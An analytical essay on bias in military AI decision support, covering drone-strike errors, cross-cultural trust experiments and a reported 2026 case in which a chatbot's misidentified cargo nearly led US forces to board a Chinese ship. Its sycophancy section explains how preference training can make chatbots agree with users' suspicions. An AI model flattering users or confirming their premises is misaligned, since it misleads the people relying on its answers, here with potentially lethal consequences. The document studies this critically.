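A report that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies may have been persuasive because it came in at about the time the men were unloading bags and jugs. But a team that has many reports and is watching a car make many stops will probably find some match by chance. If each of six reports had a one-in-ten chance of fitting what the car was doing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one match would be 47%. Even the flames after the strike seemed to support the original belief, because they were larger than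 the missile alone should have caused. McKenzie said the most likely cause was a propane tank.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people about the strike. A summary of his classified report, the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), blames "execution errors", confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, and finds no violation of the law. According to Janes, Said told reporters that he had no reason to question the intelligence itself. The failure was in connecting it to that house and car. The Intercept (2021) was harsher, concluding from his account that picking up a laptop bag and driving a common car had been enough to make Ahmadi look dangerous.

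### Was culture the cause?

Another, simpler explanation for both strikes is that the people who ordered them had poor information, worried about the soldiers they were protecting, and worked in organisations that functioned badly. On the night of the Uruzgan strike, the duty officer at the Kandahar headquarters had little training and had been in his post for three weeks, and his senior officers were asleep. The ground commander requested aircraft as a precaution, but the helicopter crews thought soldiers were already under attack. Under the rules of engagement, an "imminent" threat did not have to be immediate, which made it easier to justify attacking vehicles 21 kilometres away.

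The pilot defended his talk of flanking as the most conservative call because it kept American soldiers safe. In signal detection terms, he set a low threshold for raising the alarm because missing an attack seemed so dangerous. He might have made the same choice about a convoy in any country.

The Uruzgan record also gives reasons to doubt that outsiders' ignorance was the main problem. The Florida screeners watched the same video as the crew and knew no more about Afghan life, but they saw children and a convoy driving away. Like the crew, they also saw rifles that didn't exist. One screener complained that the crew's desire to attack was distorting its judgment. The Afghan forces at Khod told the Americans that nobody drove down from there at night with their lights on, and that the vehicles were bringing reinforcements. Local knowledge made the mistake worse in this case, perhaps because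 the people who had it were also expecting an attack.

The controller had decided that the vehicles were hostile more than an hour before the passengers knelt to pray. The cultural assumptions in the transcript therefore can't have started that belief, though they may have helped sustain it. The transcript shows that the crew treated prayer and loose clothing as signs of hostility, when neither could distinguish the Taliban from other Afghans. It doesn't show whether the strike would have gone ahead if the crew had known this.

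There is much less public evidence about the Kabul strike. Said's full report is classified, and no transcript is available of what the operators said to each other as they watched. "Confirmation bias" describes how they kept a belief, but it doesn't explain whether they misread Ahmadi because they didn't know how people in Kabul live or because they had just received 60 warnings. McKenzie said that it was "not a rushed strike" but also that his forces were under "extreme time pressure". Both statements can be true. The operators watched the car for eight hours, which is a long time, but they needed to compare what they saw with the driver's normal day, and eight hours is too short to learn what that looks like.

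Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that Said repeatedly warned against drawing wider conclusions from a "very unique" strike, but argues that the method has deeper problems. Some caution is reasonable. Investigators examined these cases because they ended in disaster, and the same assumptions may have led crews to the right answer elsewhere. To find out how often these assumptions mislead crews, a researcher would also need records of strikes that hit real fighters and of suspicious vehicles that crews decided to leave alone.

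Cultural ignorance and threat warnings can both explain the same misreading. A warning raises an operator's initial estimate of the odds that someone is a threat, and ignorance of local life makes ordinary behaviour seem like a reason to raise it further. An operator who has heard 60 warnings needs only one or two details that are not evidence of a threat to conclude that there is one.

### What an AI label would add

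An AI system could make some of these assumptions permanent. Bruun and Bo, two SIPRI researchers, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign that someone is an enemy, although migrant workers also use them. Suppose 80 of a city's 100 fighters and 2,000 of its 5,000 migrant workers use these cards. The system would flag 2,080 people, fewer than one in 25 of them fighters. Software can apply this mistaken idea to a whole city in an afternoon, far more people than a drone pilot can misjudge one convoy at a time.

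*Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (Acheson, 2025) compares this with American "signature strikes", in which forces attacked people for their patterns of behaviour without knowing who they were. Acheson, who directs a disarmament campaign group, fears that programmers could write such patterns into code. Acheson adds that reporters found the human check on a target from Israel's Lavender system involved little more than confirming that he was male.

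A fixed category could sometimes be better than human improvisation. In Uruzgan, "possible children" became "adolescents" in about two minutes, although nothing on the ground had changed. A model that had labelled two of the figures as children would not have changed the label because an annoyed pilot disagreed, and it would have left a record for the commander to look up. But a fixed list has no category for people travelling at night because they fear the Taliban, and if the nearest label is "convoy", the reader starts with a military word.

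A numerical score can stay attached to a label when one person passes a message to another, while the word "possible" is easily dropped. But a score such as "hostile pattern, 0.8" may already combine the hour, the route and the number of men, so an operator who sees on the video that it is night may count the darkness twice. And if the model learned from analysts who thought night driving was suspicious, the score makes their assumption look like a measurement.

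The loss of raw evidence worries me most. The Florida screeners could object to the crew's account because they were watching the people, not only a map with labelled vehicles. The ground commander, who relied on the crew's descriptions, was much less able to object. An AI label can put more operators in the commander's position, especially if they have only seconds to accept or reject it.

The same applies to people whom the software fails to notice. When reviewers rewatched the footage of the Kabul strike, they found a few partly hidden figures moving in the courtyard. A good detector might have spotted them in time. But Bruun and Bo warn that a system can miss civilians who look or move unlike the people in its training data, such as wheelchair users, and an operator who reads "no civilians detected" has less reason to look again. Similarly, Blanchard and Bruun write that a system that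 learned to recognise protected sites from Western churches may not recognise places of worship elsewhere. An operator who grew up with the same churches might not notice that the system had failed to mark one.

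## Does the operator's own national or military culture change trust in machines?

National culture clearly affects what people say about automation, but it has a smaller and less consistent effect on whether they follow a machine's advice. Most of the evidence comes from airline pilots and students. Armed forces also have their own cultures, and a soldier who follows an AI system because a general approved it may not trust the system.

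### What Hofstede's dimensions predict

Researchers who compare countries often start from the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who surveyed IBM employees around the world in the late 1960s and early 1970s. He scored countries on several dimensions of culture. In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues work out what three of these dimensions would mean for people who use machines.

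Power distance is how far people accept that some members of society have more power than others. Where it is high, juniors take instructions from seniors without much argument, so an operator may treat a machine as an authority and trust it quickly. The United States scores 40 for power distance, Taiwan 58 and Turkey 66.

Individualism is how far people look after themselves and their close family, rather than a larger group that protects them in return for loyalty. The United States scores 91, Turkey 37 and Taiwan 17. Chien and colleagues suggest that people in less individualistic societies may quickly accept a machine as a helper but take longer to forgive its mistakes.

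Uncertainty avoidance is how threatened people feel by unknown situations. The United States scores 46, Taiwan 69 and Turkey 85. People in high-scoring countries prefer clear rules and predictable events, so an unreliable machine should bother them more. In *An Empirical Model of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues imagine an operator from such a culture who works by hand to avoid even a slight chance of a machine error. A self-confident operator might also work by hand, but because he thinks he can do better than the machine. Evidence that the machine rarely fails might persuade the first operator to use it, but not the second.

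These predictions don't fit together well. On power distance alone, Turkish operators should defer to machines the most, but Chien and colleagues combined Hofstede's scores with a newer theory of "dignity", "face" and "honour" cultures and expected Taiwanese operators to defer the most. In this theory, Americans tend to trust others until they have a reason not to, Taiwanese people rely on a stable hierarchy, and Turkish people are slower to trust because they have to guard their reputations. Chien and colleagues also argue that high power distance makes people slow to trust again after a disappointment, yet use it to predict that Taiwanese operators will recover their trust fastest. If a theory can support both predictions, almost any result will seem to confirm it.

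The main criticism of Hofstede's scores is that a national average is a poor guide to a particular person or profession. In the survey that Chien and colleagues gave before their experiment, American students rated their trust in automation at 3.69 out of 5 on average, and Turkish students at 3.26. The ratings varied so much within each country that a randomly chosen American student would be more trusting than a randomly chosen Turkish student only about 70% of the time. Soldiers are also not a random sample of their country, because armies select and train them. The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice much less often than young civilians did.

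### Pilots and students

National differences persist within a shared profession, at least in attitudes. *National Culture and Flight Deck Automation* (Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt, 1997) reports a survey of 5,879 airline pilots from 12 nations. Among pilots of automated aircraft, the range between nations in agreement with the survey's 11 statements averaged 53 percentage points. Nations differed most in how much their pilots liked and preferred automation. The range between nations was about four times the range between airlines in the same nation, and about six times the difference between pilots of automated and standard aircraft.

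These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the importance of nationality. The gap between the highest and lowest of 12 groups will usually be larger than the gap between two groups, because there are more groups to vary. Even if nationality and type of aircraft mattered equally, you would expect the gap between nationalities to be nearly three times the gap between aircraft types. Six times is well above that, so the national differences are probably real. But the survey recorded pilots' opinions, not what they did when the automation was wrong.

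Chien and colleagues measured behaviour as well as opinions. They recruited 120 students in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey to control five simulated drones. When a drone reached its destination, a "target finder" searched the scene. A red border and a box indicated a probable target, a yellow border and a box indicated a less certain one, and a green border meant that a target was unlikely. Students could attack, declare the scene safe, or first wait three seconds for a sharper picture. The red and green signals were right 80% of the time. The yellow signal was right 80% of the time for some students and 20% for others.

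Turkish students reported the least trust in the target finder but also checked it the least, so an army using a trust questionnaire to find its most careful operators would have picked the wrong group. They asked for the sharper picture 42% of the time, compared with 48% for Americans and 51% for Taiwanese students. Overall, the three groups followed the alarms about equally often, but the Turkish students accepted more false alarms and fewer correct ones than the Americans did.

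The table uses the published statistics to compare the effects of nationality and the target finder's reliability. It gives the approximate share of the variation between results that each explains, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis.

| What the researchers measured | Nationality | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in the target finder | 2–5% | 3% |
| Correct decisions about targets | 6% | 2% |
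| How often students asked for a sharper picture | 2% | Almost none |
| How often students followed an alarm | 0.3%, not significant | 77% |

The 77% is partly built into the measure, so it doesn't prove that people everywhere respond mainly to how good a machine is. Even a student who ignores the border and looks only at the picture will agree with fewer of the yellow warnings when most of them are false. On the other three measures, nationality mattered about as much as reliability or more, although neither mattered much.

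### When the machine gives no reason

The students also had to stop their drones from colliding or entering danger zones. Chien, Lewis and colleagues report this part of the experiment in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*. Some students had a planner that offered a new route without showing why the drone needed one. Others had the same planner and also saw the predicted danger marked on the map.

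When the danger wasn't marked, Taiwanese students accepted an average of 11.25 new routes, about twice as many as the American and Turkish students, who averaged 5.47. When it was marked, the Taiwanese average rose to 14.67 and the others' to about 13, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between countries. Students' stated trust predicted how many routes they accepted when they couldn't see the danger, but not when they could. This makes sense because people who can't check a machine's reasons have to rely on their general attitude to machines, so culture can influence them most in that situation.

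The Taiwanese students came closest to calibrated reliance, so it is hard to justify Chien and colleagues' description of their behaviour as automation bias. The warnings were right 90% of the time and the suggested routes always avoided the danger, so accepting every route would have prevented all the collisions between drones and added only a few unnecessary detours. The Americans and Turks rejected advice they should have taken. If the planner had usually been wrong, the same willingness to accept unexplained advice would have made the Taiwanese students the worst of the three groups.

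There are other reasons to be careful with these results. Only about 30 students per country used each version of the planner, and the analysis seems to treat each student's two sessions as coming from different people, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have differed for reasons unrelated to national culture. The Americans studied information science, while the others studied business. The Turkish students used computers for about 18 hours a week, compared with 25 for the Americans and 30 for the Taiwanese. Less practice with computers, rather than honour culture, could explain why the Turkish students used the target finder less well.

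The aircraft experiment by Horowitz and Kahn had far more participants, about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. But Horowitz and Kahn wanted to study knowledge of AI, not culture, and chose these countries mainly for their investment in AI, importance in international security and regional variety. Their preprint does not report switching rates by country.

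The preprint's results do limit how large the national differences could be. All the factors in the main models, including country, explain only about 2% of the variation in whether a person switched answers in a given round. Average switching rates could still differ by several percentage points between countries, because a single yes-or-no choice is hard to predict. The published totals can't show whether Japanese participants, for example, deferred to the AI more than Swedish ones.

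### Rank, speed and orders

Even an officer from an egalitarian society works in a hierarchy. An analyst who rejects a flagged target may have to contradict the general who approved the system as well as the system itself. To see how this could affect decisions, suppose that an analyst thinks only about the consequences for his own career. He will reject a flag if:

p × (blame for approving a wrong flag) > (1 − p) × (blame for rejecting a right one) + (trouble caused by objecting)

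Suppose an AI system flags someone as a target, and an operator must approve or reject the flag. If either mistake would bring him 10 points of blame and objecting causes no trouble, he rejects any flag that he thinks is more likely wrong than right. Now suppose that his superiors have approved the system. If he approves a wrong flag, he can put some of the blame on the software, so he gets only 3 points. Objecting means an awkward conversation, which he minds as much as 1 point of blame. He will now reject a flag only if he is at least 85% sure that it is wrong, so he could approve a strike on someone he thinks is probably harmless.

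This would look like automation bias in the records. But the analyst doesn't believe the machine, so teaching him about its error rate won't help. The numbers are invented, and the incentives could also have the opposite effect. An officer who expects to take all the blame for a mistaken strike may reject too many flags. This might partly explain why Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were less willing to approve strikes recommended by AI.

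Chien and colleagues predicted that Taiwanese operators would trust a machine more than other operators would if their organisation encouraged its use, and they report partial support. But they didn't vary whether anyone encouraged the students to use the target finder, so the experiment couldn't test the prediction. An order to adopt AI could also increase its use without increasing trust. The user numbers that officials quote for Maven and GenAI.mil don't separate staff who find these systems helpful from staff whose commander told them to log in.

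Time pressure had a small effect in the drone experiment. When Chien and colleagues doubled the drones' speed, students followed the target finder's alarms more often, and the change explained about 2% of the variation, more than nationality did. Yet the share of correct decisions rose from 74% to 78% among Turkish students and from 78% to 82% among Taiwanese students. The students' own judgment was no better than the target finder's, so relying on the target finder more probably helped them. Rushing could do more harm to the decisions of an analyst who is better than the software.

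Pfaff thinks that the American army's way of working also makes it hard for officers to change their minds. Staff members have fixed roles and follow set steps to turn information into a decision and then into orders. This helps them get things done, but when something fails, officers tend to change how they pursue a goal rather than ask whether they misunderstood the situation. If he is right, an analyst who doubts an early label will find it harder to object after other officers have built a plan on it.

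Trust in machines may also differ between branches of an armed force. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, recommend military aviation as a model for training people to use AI. Christianson is an Air Force colonel and Herdt a Navy helicopter pilot. They note that aircrews train repeatedly, are continuously evaluated, and learn both to interpret their instruments and to trust them. The habit of trusting instruments could help or hurt when operators interpret AI outputs. A pilot in cloud is usually right to believe the altimeter over his own senses, but a label such as "possible launcher" is a guess about what an object is, so operators should question it more than an altitude reading. Christianson and colleagues offer no data comparing aviators with infantry officers or intelligence analysts, so their suggestion is a reasonable idea to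 test.

### What officers write about their own biases

Military writers in different countries worry about different mistakes. The American articles are mostly about procedures and technology. Pfaff criticises the staff process. Christianson and colleagues worry that soldiers will trust new systems too much and take more risks, as drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. They also warn against rushing AI into service to beat a rival, and compare this with Boeing's 737 Max. Boeing hurried to update an old design, and the plane's flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. Neither article discusses what American officers assume about people from other cultures.

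Kodilkar, a colonel in the Indian Army, is more willing to use his own country's failures as examples in *Human Biases and Errors*. He writes that India didn't expect a war with China after independence, and that friendly diplomacy until the late 1950s seemed to confirm this view. India was therefore badly prepared when war came in 1962. He calls this error the "illusion of validity", or being too confident in a judgment because new information happens to fit it.

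Kodilkar also criticises foreign strategists who explain China's behaviour through the board game Go. He says that after one writer noticed a resemblance between the game and Chinese policy, others kept seeing it, although China may have no such intention. But he himself describes China's strategy as "salami slicing", or gaining ground through steps too small to provoke a response, and says that AI systems must learn to look for small steps by an enemy. India has reason to take this seriously because of the trouble on its border. However, a system trained to look for salami slicing could flag a new hut or a repaired road as part of a plan, and an Indian officer who already expects such a plan may not question the result.

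For years, Chinese military newspapers have criticized their own officers with a slogan about the "five incapables", meaning commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. The slogan is about competence rather than bias, but it could affect how officers use AI. A commander who has often heard that officers like him can't judge a situation may be glad to let a machine do it, or his superiors may prefer the machine's judgment to his.

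Defenders of the Israeli army's methods tend to emphasise its procedures, in which lawyers, engineers and senior intelligence officers review proposed targets before a commander decides. These procedures set out what is supposed to happen, but they do not show how often reviewers reject a target or whether they do so equally for different groups. Israel is the only one of these four countries for which this comparison has an experiment with serving personnel, *Black Box Warfare*. The evidence for the other three comes from officers' opinions or official procedures.

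### One score, two armies

In a coalition headquarters, an AI system gives a parked lorry a score of 0.7 for being a rocket launcher. Two majors from different armies know that seven in ten flags with this score have been right. One nominates the lorry as a target, and the other wants to send a drone for a closer look. They might attribute the disagreement to national character, believing that one army trusts machines and the other doesn't.

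A colleague could find out more by asking each major, before any talk of a strike, how likely the lorry is to be a launcher. If both say 70%, they trust the machine equally but disagree about how sure they need to be before attacking. That difference may come from their countries' rules of engagement, and neither need be biased. If one says 70% and the other 40%, they disagree about the machine or know different things about the lorry. Showing them what the model detected might then bring them closer, as marking the danger on the map did for the students.

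The disagreement is more dangerous if nobody notices it. Suppose half of the launchers a system flags are real. Analysts from one army confirm 95 of every 100 flags, including all 50 correct ones, because they seldom contradict an approved system. Analysts from the other army also confirm all 50 correct flags but only five wrong ones. A "confirmed" launcher then has a 53% chance of being real if the first army reports it and a 91% chance if the second does. A commander who receives both reports sees the same word and may treat them the same way.

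None of the experiments described here tested this. Their participants worked alone, and the researchers compared nationalities afterwards. Airlines with multinational crews have a similar problem, and *Cockpit Culture Clash* (Pierobon, 2026) recommends training that builds a professional culture strong enough to override national habits. Coalition staffs could try the same, but a shared profession may not be enough, since the pilots in Sherman's survey still disagreed widely about automation.

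## What changes when the AI is a chatbot that answers the analyst's questions?

A detector gives the same output to everyone who looks at the same image, so two officers who disagree about a parked lorry still see the same score. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes a reply by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text that includes the user's question. Two analysts with the same evidence but different suspicions can therefore get different answers, and each may believe that the machine has independently confirmed their suspicion.

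A chatbot's accuracy is also harder to state, because it can depend on how the analyst asks the question. An army can test a detector on 10,000 images and tell operators how often its flags are right. But a chatbot might be right 95% of the time when testers ask neutral questions and only 70% of the time when tired analysts ask leading ones. An analyst who knew only the first figure would trust the chatbot too much.

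### How a suspicion comes back as an answer

In an invented example, an analyst reads that a lorry delivered four tonnes of urea fertiliser at night to a walled compound in a farming district. People can also make bombs with urea. The analyst could ask the chatbot, "What could explain this delivery, and how could we tell the explanations apart?" A good reply might list the planting season, a store shared by several farms, smuggling and bomb-making, and suggest checking whether the same lorry came last spring.

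But the analyst has just come from a briefing about a bomb-making network and types, "Explain how this delivery fits the network's preparations for an attack." The chatbot replies with four paragraphs about how bomb-makers use urea, how walls hide their work and how night deliveries avoid checkpoints. Every sentence may be true, but the reply leaves out the farmers because the analyst didn't ask about them. If the analyst pastes the reply into a report, the commander gets a one-sided case without seeing the question that produced it.

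Under Bayes' rule, a reply supports the analyst's suspicion only if the chatbot would have been less likely to write it had the suspicion been wrong. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the fertiliser is for bombs. The leading question would get a supportive reply 95% of the time if the fertiliser were for bombs and 90% if it weren't, so a supportive reply should raise the analyst's estimate only to 31%. But the analyst may treat the reply like the opinion of a colleague who studied the case separately, and who would support the suspicion 90% of the time if it were right and 10% if it were wrong. The analyst's estimate would then rise to 79%.

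If the chatbot searches a database before it answers, the wording of the question can also affect which documents it finds. A search for the network's bombs will mostly return reports about bombs. The reply may then cite several real documents, which makes it look better researched than it is.

Leading questions aren't new. A junior officer given the same instructions might write the same four paragraphs, but one who knew the district might also mention that the compound belongs to a farmers' cooperative. A chatbot can also challenge a weak premise if it has the relevant information and its developers have trained it to.

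### Why a chatbot may agree with its user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the view its user has shown. It can distort the answer even to an open question, for example if the analyst adds, "I'm fairly sure this is for bombs."

Part of the cause is the way developers train chatbots. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developers build a second model that predicts these choices as scores, and train the chatbot to write answers that score well. If people like answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. The standard equations show how training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit:

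chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

odds of writing A rather than B after training = odds before training × e^((score of A − score of B) ÷ β)

The smaller β is, the more training can change the chatbot's earlier behaviour. Suppose the chatbot was equally likely before this training to agree with the analyst or to mention the farmers, and people prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time. The agreeable answer then scores about 0.2 higher. If β is 0.1, the trained chatbot will agree about 88% of the time. Real training is more complicated, because people also prefer accurate answers and developers can reward disagreement.

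In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Testers can measure sycophancy by asking a chatbot the same questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion. If it gets 85 of 100 right when the user gives no opinion and 70 when the user gives a wrong one, the opinion has lowered its score by 15. The added text must contain only an opinion, because new information should change the answer. If the analyst writes that a patrol found detonators in the sacks, a chatbot that then rates the sacks as more suspicious isn't being sycophantic.

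Even a careful test of this sort may not predict how a chatbot will behave in intelligence work. When challenged, a chatbot might keep its answer to an arithmetic problem, where the answer is clear, but change its interpretation of an ambiguous delivery. Developers also change their models often, so last year's score may not apply to the version the analyst uses.

### Whose view of the world does the model have?

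A chatbot can be slanted even if it ignores its user's opinions. Language models learn from text, and some countries have produced much more of that text than others. An American analyst might try to avoid mirror-imaging by asking a chatbot how an Iranian commander would see a naval exercise. If the model learned about Iranian commanders mostly from American writers, its reply will be an American idea of the Iranian view. The analyst may then feel more certain because the reply seems to present the Iranian side.

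A foreign-policy test for national slant gives the model the same crisis several times and changes only the names of the countries. If the model recommends a blockade against one country and talks with another, the names caused the difference. The model may be responding to real facts it associates with each name, such as the country's allies, weapons and past behaviour, rather than showing prejudice. A better test would state the relevant facts in the scenario and add a version with invented countries to show what the model recommends without real names. Testers should also ask in more than one language, since the model may have learned different accounts of the same conflict in each.

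Asking several agencies for their views protects an army less if they all use the same model. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion article that warns about this and argues that users' beliefs shape what they ask. Suppose the odds that a site is hostile start at 1 to 9, and three agencies each report evidence that triples them. If the reports are independent, the chance that the site is hostile rises to 75%. If all three repeat one model's judgment, it rises only to 25%, even though the commander still sees three agencies agree.

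### Following a chatbot that is wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how often people notice that a chatbot is wrong, using civilians at the Wharton School and short reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

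In the first experiment, 121 people solved puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80%.

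People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it had the right answer and 32% when it had the wrong one. The last two figures include puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot, so they understate the effect of consulting it.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt the machine's answer with little scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, where the person still directs the reasoning. The chatbot misled people less often than the 80% suggests, because some would have made the same mistake without it. Most people working alone got the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that tends to occur to people anyway. The chatbot was right about half the time, so people with access to it still solved about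 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than those without.

This weakness in the figure makes the experiment more relevant to biased analysts. An analyst's suspicion is also a tempting first answer, and a chatbot that supports it with an explanation gives the analyst a reason to stop thinking. But the researchers chose the wrong answers in advance, so the experiment didn't test sycophancy. The puzzles also gave participants no reason to be prejudiced against anyone.

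The second experiment compared 257 people who had no time limit with 228 who had 30 seconds per puzzle. In the table, frequent users are people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

| What the researchers measured | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 47% | 33% |
| Puzzles solved by frequent users when the chatbot was right | 80% | 71% |
| Puzzles solved by frequent users when the chatbot was wrong | 20% | 12% |
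| How often people who consulted it followed a right answer | 80% | 67% |
| How often people who consulted it followed a wrong answer | 75% | 72% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, but it didn't make them follow wrong answers more often. Shaw and Nave do report more surrender under time pressure when they combine all their experiments and compare people who followed a wrong answer with people who corrected it. The odds were 3.2 times as high, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.03 to 9.88. Much of the change came from people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but failed to find the right one. An analyst in a hurry might similarly doubt the fertiliser story but have no time to ask about the farmers.

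In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. An analyst rarely gets this kind of feedback, because nobody can confirm right away what was in the compound.

In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Those who got more wrong answers from the chatbot weren't detectably less confident. "I don't know" is often the right answer for an intelligence analyst, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to give that answer when they have AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

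Unlike the West Point cadets, who had to identify the aircraft before they saw any advice, the Wharton participants could consult the chatbot before doing any thinking, and probably did so most when they were unsure. Analysts can use chatbots in the same way, but they know more about their subject than the participants knew about puzzles, so they may be better at spotting a bad answer.

### The Chinese ship

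In September 2026, CNN reported that an analyst's use of a chatbot had nearly led to a military operation. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

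The story relies on anonymous sources, and not all of them supported every detail. In Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources said that the military moved to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false".

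An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in this format. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the intelligence more closely, discovered that a chatbot had been used and called the operation off.

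Many outlets repeated the story within days, but they relayed CNN's account rather than independently confirming it. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. In China, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes an academic who warns about putting speed before verification. Neither government appears to have confirmed or denied the account.

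CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former official told CNN that the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, so knowing which it was may not reveal much about how the model behaves. It would be more useful to know who chose the evidence, because an analyst who selects the documents can leave out those that don't fit a suspicion. Most accounts describe the chatbot combining public information with secret intercepts, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes the analyst feeding it both.

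TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* also notes that nobody has said what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

The published accounts don't establish whether prior suspicion of China or Iran contributed to the false report. They don't give the analyst's question, and none reports a source blaming prejudice. Suspicion may have played a part, since the United States was at war with Iran, partly over its nuclear programme, and an American analyst might well have been looking for nuclear cargo on a Chinese ship. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged 'nuclear' cargo* describes the supposed components as going to Iran, but according to The Straits Times, CNN did not specify where the ship was bound.

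The error could have happened even if no one involved had a view about China. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or confidently state false things, and one source told CNN that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. The analyst might have asked a neutral question about an unfamiliar chemical and got a wrong answer. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that some sources blamed pressure to work faster, and that several told CNN younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny.

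Prior suspicion might also have been reasonable, depending on its basis. Suppose a chatbot recognises nuclear components 90% of the time and wrongly reports them on one ordinary ship in 1,000. If one ship in 10,000 carries such components, a report of them has only about an 8% chance of being right. If separate intelligence has narrowed the search to a group in which one ship in 100 carries them, the chance is about 90%. A Chinese flag and a wartime route would not justify that much confidence if thousands of innocent ships had them too. If the analyst included the separate intelligence in the question, the chatbot's answer already reflects it.

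The chat log, if it still exists, could help investigators find out whether suspicion played a part. They could put the original question to the same version of the chatbot many times, then do the same with a neutrally worded question and with one that changes only the ship's nationality. If the chatbot kept finding nuclear components whatever the wording or the flag, the problem was probably in the model or the underlying intelligence. If it found them only when the question mentioned nuclear weapons or China, the wording helped produce the answer.

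## What do the known cases of military error show?

Nobody outside the US government can read the chat log behind the false report about the Chinese ship, but investigators have left much fuller records of some older military errors. In the best-known cases, sailors in 1988 misread a machine's correct output, and soldiers in 2003 believed output that was wrong. The public evidence on the recent cases from Gaza and Iran is weaker, but the main problem there may have been the rules or the data.

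### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus had just left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and was climbing on its way to Dubai. The crew of the Vincennes were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and thought the plane was an F-14 fighter diving at them.

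The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and displays. The official inquiry doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' account, in which Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner and the crew rejected this output. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded what Aegis tracked and which buttons the operators pressed. The tapes show that the plane climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Its transponder, a device that answers radar queries with a code, was using Mode III, as civilian aircraft do. But military aircraft can use Mode III too, and the radar couldn't tell a large plane from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his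 endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

As the plane flew out over the water, an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". About three minutes later, another operator tagged it "F-14" on the ship's large screens. Anyone who then looked up saw an identification that matched the crew's view because the crew had entered it themselves.

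The F-14 identification came from a separate device for querying transponders. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it took off, then left the device set to the airfield's distance for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. The device briefly picked up a military code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day was carrying signals unusually far. The supervisor had also checked the airline timetable, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes late.

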